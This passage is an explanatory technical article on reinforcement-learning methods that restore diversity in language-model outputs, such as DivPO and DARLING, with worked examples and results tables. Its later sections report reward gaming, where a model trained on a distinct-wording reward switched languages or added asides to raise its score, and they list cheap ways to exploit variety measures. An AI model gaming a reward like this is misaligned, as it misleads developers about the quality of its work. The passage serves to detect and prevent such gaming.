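Suppose two correct solutions both score 1, the reference model produces one nine times as often as the other, and β is 0.1. The rarer solution gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22. Under the formula for the optimal model, that bonus multiplies the rarer solution's odds by nine, so the two become equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original scores.

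GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But MARA makes individual good texts equally likely, so an idea that can be written in more ways will still appear more often. If there are 1,000 good texts that compare time to a river and 100 that compare it to a weaver, the ideal MARA model will produce the river comparison ten times as often.

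The bonus is also largest for the least likely text. The log probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 100 nats, which gives a bonus of 10 points at β = 0.1. If a reward model mistakenly passes a bizarre answer, MARA makes the mistake worse. The method therefore seems best suited to tasks with short answers and reliable automatic checks.

Sinha and colleagues correct for popularity during training instead. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's score by the fraction of answers in its group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 answers reach solution A and 4 reach solution B, and all score 1, the scaled scores are 1.33 for A and 4 for B. Each solution's scores then total 16, so training no longer reinforces the common one more strongly.

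Without a KL penalty, this training ends up giving each outcome a probability proportional to its score. In the cat-name example, "Miso" scored 0.81 and twenty other names scored 0.79, so "Miso" would get 4.9% of the answers and each of the others 4.8%. But poor answers get a share too. If another 200 names each scored 0.40, they would together make up 83% of the answers, so the method is safer when wrong answers score zero.

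Sinha and colleagues tested it on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions, and measured how many of these the trained model could find:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causes consistent with experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures consistent with a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules consistent with observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

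The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 settings tried on the first puzzle. All 15 beat GRPO, but with groups of four answers the figure was 17.6%, because four answers are too few to estimate how common each outcome is.

The method also requires outcomes that software can count. Sixteen stories will almost always all be different, so each would have a share of one sixteenth, and dividing every score by the same number leaves their relative scores unchanged. Even on tasks with countable outcomes, Sinha and colleagues found that the model settled on a few ways of reaching each one.

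Slocum and colleagues change the penalty itself. KL divergence is cross-entropy (how unlikely the model's answers are under the reference model) minus entropy. In the standard objective, β sets the weight of both. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, η:

average score + η × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimal probability of an answer is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/η) × exp(R(y)/η). The table shows the effect of raising η while β stays at 0.1.

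| η | Share of answers giving the majority view when raters split 60/40 | A 9 to 1 imbalance between equally good answers becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the standard penalty) | 98% | 9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.2 to 1 |

Raising β to 0.2 along with η would also bring the majority's share down to 88%, but would leave the 9 to 1 imbalance unchanged. The separate weight lets a developer reduce both.

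Raising η resembles raising the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. At a high temperature, every token has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, 87% of 200-token answers contain at least one error. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a conventionally trained model to 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than temperature on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures they tried, and beat every sampling method tested on six of them.

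The benefit depends on whether the task needs variety. On easy and medium mathematics problems, standard preference training did best. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved about 10% more than the standard model with 128 attempts, and it matched the standard model's 128-attempt result with only 84. Quality fell when η was very high, so the best value lay between the standard setting and full proportionality.

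*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a term to the training loss. The scores for each group of answers define a target distribution. For example, if two answers score 1 and two score 0, their targets might be 44%, 44%, 6% and 6%. The extra term penalises the squared difference between these targets and the relative probabilities the model assigns to those answers.

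On hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions reached 43.9% of the best known quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Exploring more approaches could explain these gains in quality, but the figures don't measure how varied the solutions were.

DMPO may also leave the probabilities of whole answers uneven, because it calculates the model's preferences from the average log probability per token, to avoid favouring short answers. Suppose two 500-token answers average −0.3 and −0.5 per token. DMPO treats the model's preference between them as 55 to 45, although the first answer is more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the second. The extra term could therefore be small even in a badly collapsed model.

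Changing the type of KL penalty is simpler, but it does not correct an existing imbalance, as an earlier section showed. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that forward KL and similar penalties improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and database queries, because the model keeps training on the reference model's answers. Removing the penalty can also raise pass@k, but *SAGE* (2026) warns that this often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or less accurate first attempts.

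### Rewarding difference directly

A developer can also measure how different each answer is and use the result in training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this by changing which answers the model learns from. Ordinary preference training contrasts the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

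1. Generate a pool of answers to a prompt and score them.
2. Form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. With a threshold of 30% and scores from 0 to 1, these are the answers above 0.7 and below 0.3.
3. Take the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group as the preferred one, and the most typical answer in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO.

The threshold controls how much quality the developer gives up. When the task was to list five words for a story, a threshold of 30% produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, and the quality score fell by 6.4%. In full stories, a threshold of 10% increased variety slightly with little loss of quality, but a threshold of 50% lowered the quality score below that of the original model.

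In another test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked models for 10,000 descriptions of random people. Under online training, which generates new answers as the model changes, an average of 9% of the names, cities and occupations were unique with DPO and 54% with DivPO. For occupations alone, DivPO reached 65%, or about 6,500 different jobs among 10,000 people. Real people share jobs far more often, so the model may have become more varied than the population it was describing, or it may have learned to give similar jobs different titles.

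Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to combine quality and difference. Suppose the trained model produces a piece of nonsense that no other answer resembles, and a good answer that it gives often:

| Answer | Quality | Difference | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Good but common | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

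Adding the scores rewards the nonsense more than the good answer, while multiplying them does the reverse. Adding would also work with a smaller weight on difference, since the good answer scores higher at any weight below 0.875. But the right weight depends on the scales of both scores, and multiplying avoids having to choose a weight.

Multiplying quality by difference can also rank the nonsense above the good answer. This would happen if the good answer's difference score fell below 0.125. For example, if it were one of 15 identical answers in a set of 16, it would differ from only one of the other 15. The result also depends on where the quality scale starts. Adding 1 to both quality scores changes the products to 1.1 for the nonsense and 0.36 for the good answer. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so a developer must first put them on a scale where worthless answers get about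 0.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DARLING, which multiplies quality by diversity. The model generates eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier decides which of them are equivalent. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that are not equivalent to it. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates come from a general chatbot benchmark that corrects for length, and the figures in the last two columns come from *NoveltyBench*.

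| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers out of ten | Distinct four-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality alone (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| Quality × distinct wording | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality + distinct meaning | 53.2% | 5.23 | Not reported |
| Quality × distinct meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

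Training on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and DARLING avoided this loss. In competition mathematics, DARLING also raised pass@128 by 7.6 percentage points for one model and 10.2 for a larger one. Adding the quality and variety scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them, probably because the researchers had first put both on the same scale.

The claim that rewarding variety also improves quality needs more caution, because DARLING also changes how scores are scaled. GRPO normally divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between similar answers, and DARLING omits this step. Omitting it from ordinary GRPO raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of DARLING's improvement. The omission matters for variety too, since the same reward for distinct meaning produced only 3.35 distinct answers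 when the division was kept. Developers who copy the reward but keep the standard algorithm can expect much weaker results.

### How training games a reward for variety

The difference score is a proxy score, so everything in the first section applies to it. The row for distinct wording in the table above is an example. Li and colleagues rewarded four-word runs that appeared in no other answer. The trained model's wording became more varied than the original model's, but its distinct answers fell from 5.28 to 3.59.

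The same reward failed more visibly in mathematics. The model often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, because both produce unusual runs of words. Its first-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a model trained on quality alone.

A classifier that judges meaning is harder to game, but it can still make mistakes. Li and colleagues asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, and said they didn't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, the answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, each with a few sentences of justification despite that part of the request. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but a shopper would probably count them as one suggestion.

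Other measures have weaknesses too. In the next table, only the wording row describes a failure documented in these experiments. The weaknesses in the other rows are inferred from how each score works.

| What training rewards | A cheap way to raise the score | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | Synonyms, asides or another language | Count the ideas in each set of answers |
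| Distance between embeddings | Drifting away from the question | Judge whether each answer is relevant |
| A classifier's verdict that two answers differ | New names or reasons for the same suggestion | Ask people which answers they would count as one |
| Low probability under the model | Odd phrasing or invented details | Check facts and fluency with a held-out judge |

### Safeguards

A quality threshold stops nonsense from earning credit for being unusual. It should be a fixed standard, because a relative one such as DivPO's always selects something, even when every answer is poor. But an answer that barely passes the threshold can still outscore a much better one. If the score is quality multiplied by difference and the minimum quality is 0.5, a unique answer with quality 0.51 and difference 1 scores 0.51, while a common answer with quality 0.8 and difference 0.2 scores only 0.16.

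To limit this, a developer can multiply quality by a number between 0.5 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The common answer then scores at least 0.4, and an answer less than half as good as its rival cannot win, however different it is. A narrower range protects quality more and rewards variety less.

The measure used to train a model should not also be used to judge whether the training worked. Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier for open-ended tasks on the same human labels as the *NoveltyBench* classifier, which they then used to count distinct answers. The two classifiers may share mistakes, so the rise in that count from 2.08 to 5.49 is less independent evidence of variety than it looks. A developer who trains with a classifier could audit the results by having people label the main idea in each answer, and by tracking layout and opening phrases separately. If the classifier's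 score rises but the audit finds no more variety, the model has probably learned to exploit the classifier.

Audit prompts also become less reliable with use. Each time a developer uses them to choose between checkpoints or settings, the choice favours models that happen to do well on those prompts. Replacing some of the prompts for every audit prevents this, but the developer also needs to run the reference model on the new ones, because otherwise a change in the prompts could look like a change in the model. Some prompts should have only one right answer, to check that the reward hasn't made the model vary its facts.

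People should also read whole sets of answers at regular intervals, because repetition doesn't show in a single answer. One practical way is to print 16 answers to one prompt from the trained model beside 16 from the reference model, without saying which is which. Readers then count the different ideas in each set and mark the answers they would use. If the trained model's set has more ideas but fewer usable answers, the reward for difference is too strong. If it has the same few ideas in new words, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and change the measure before training further.
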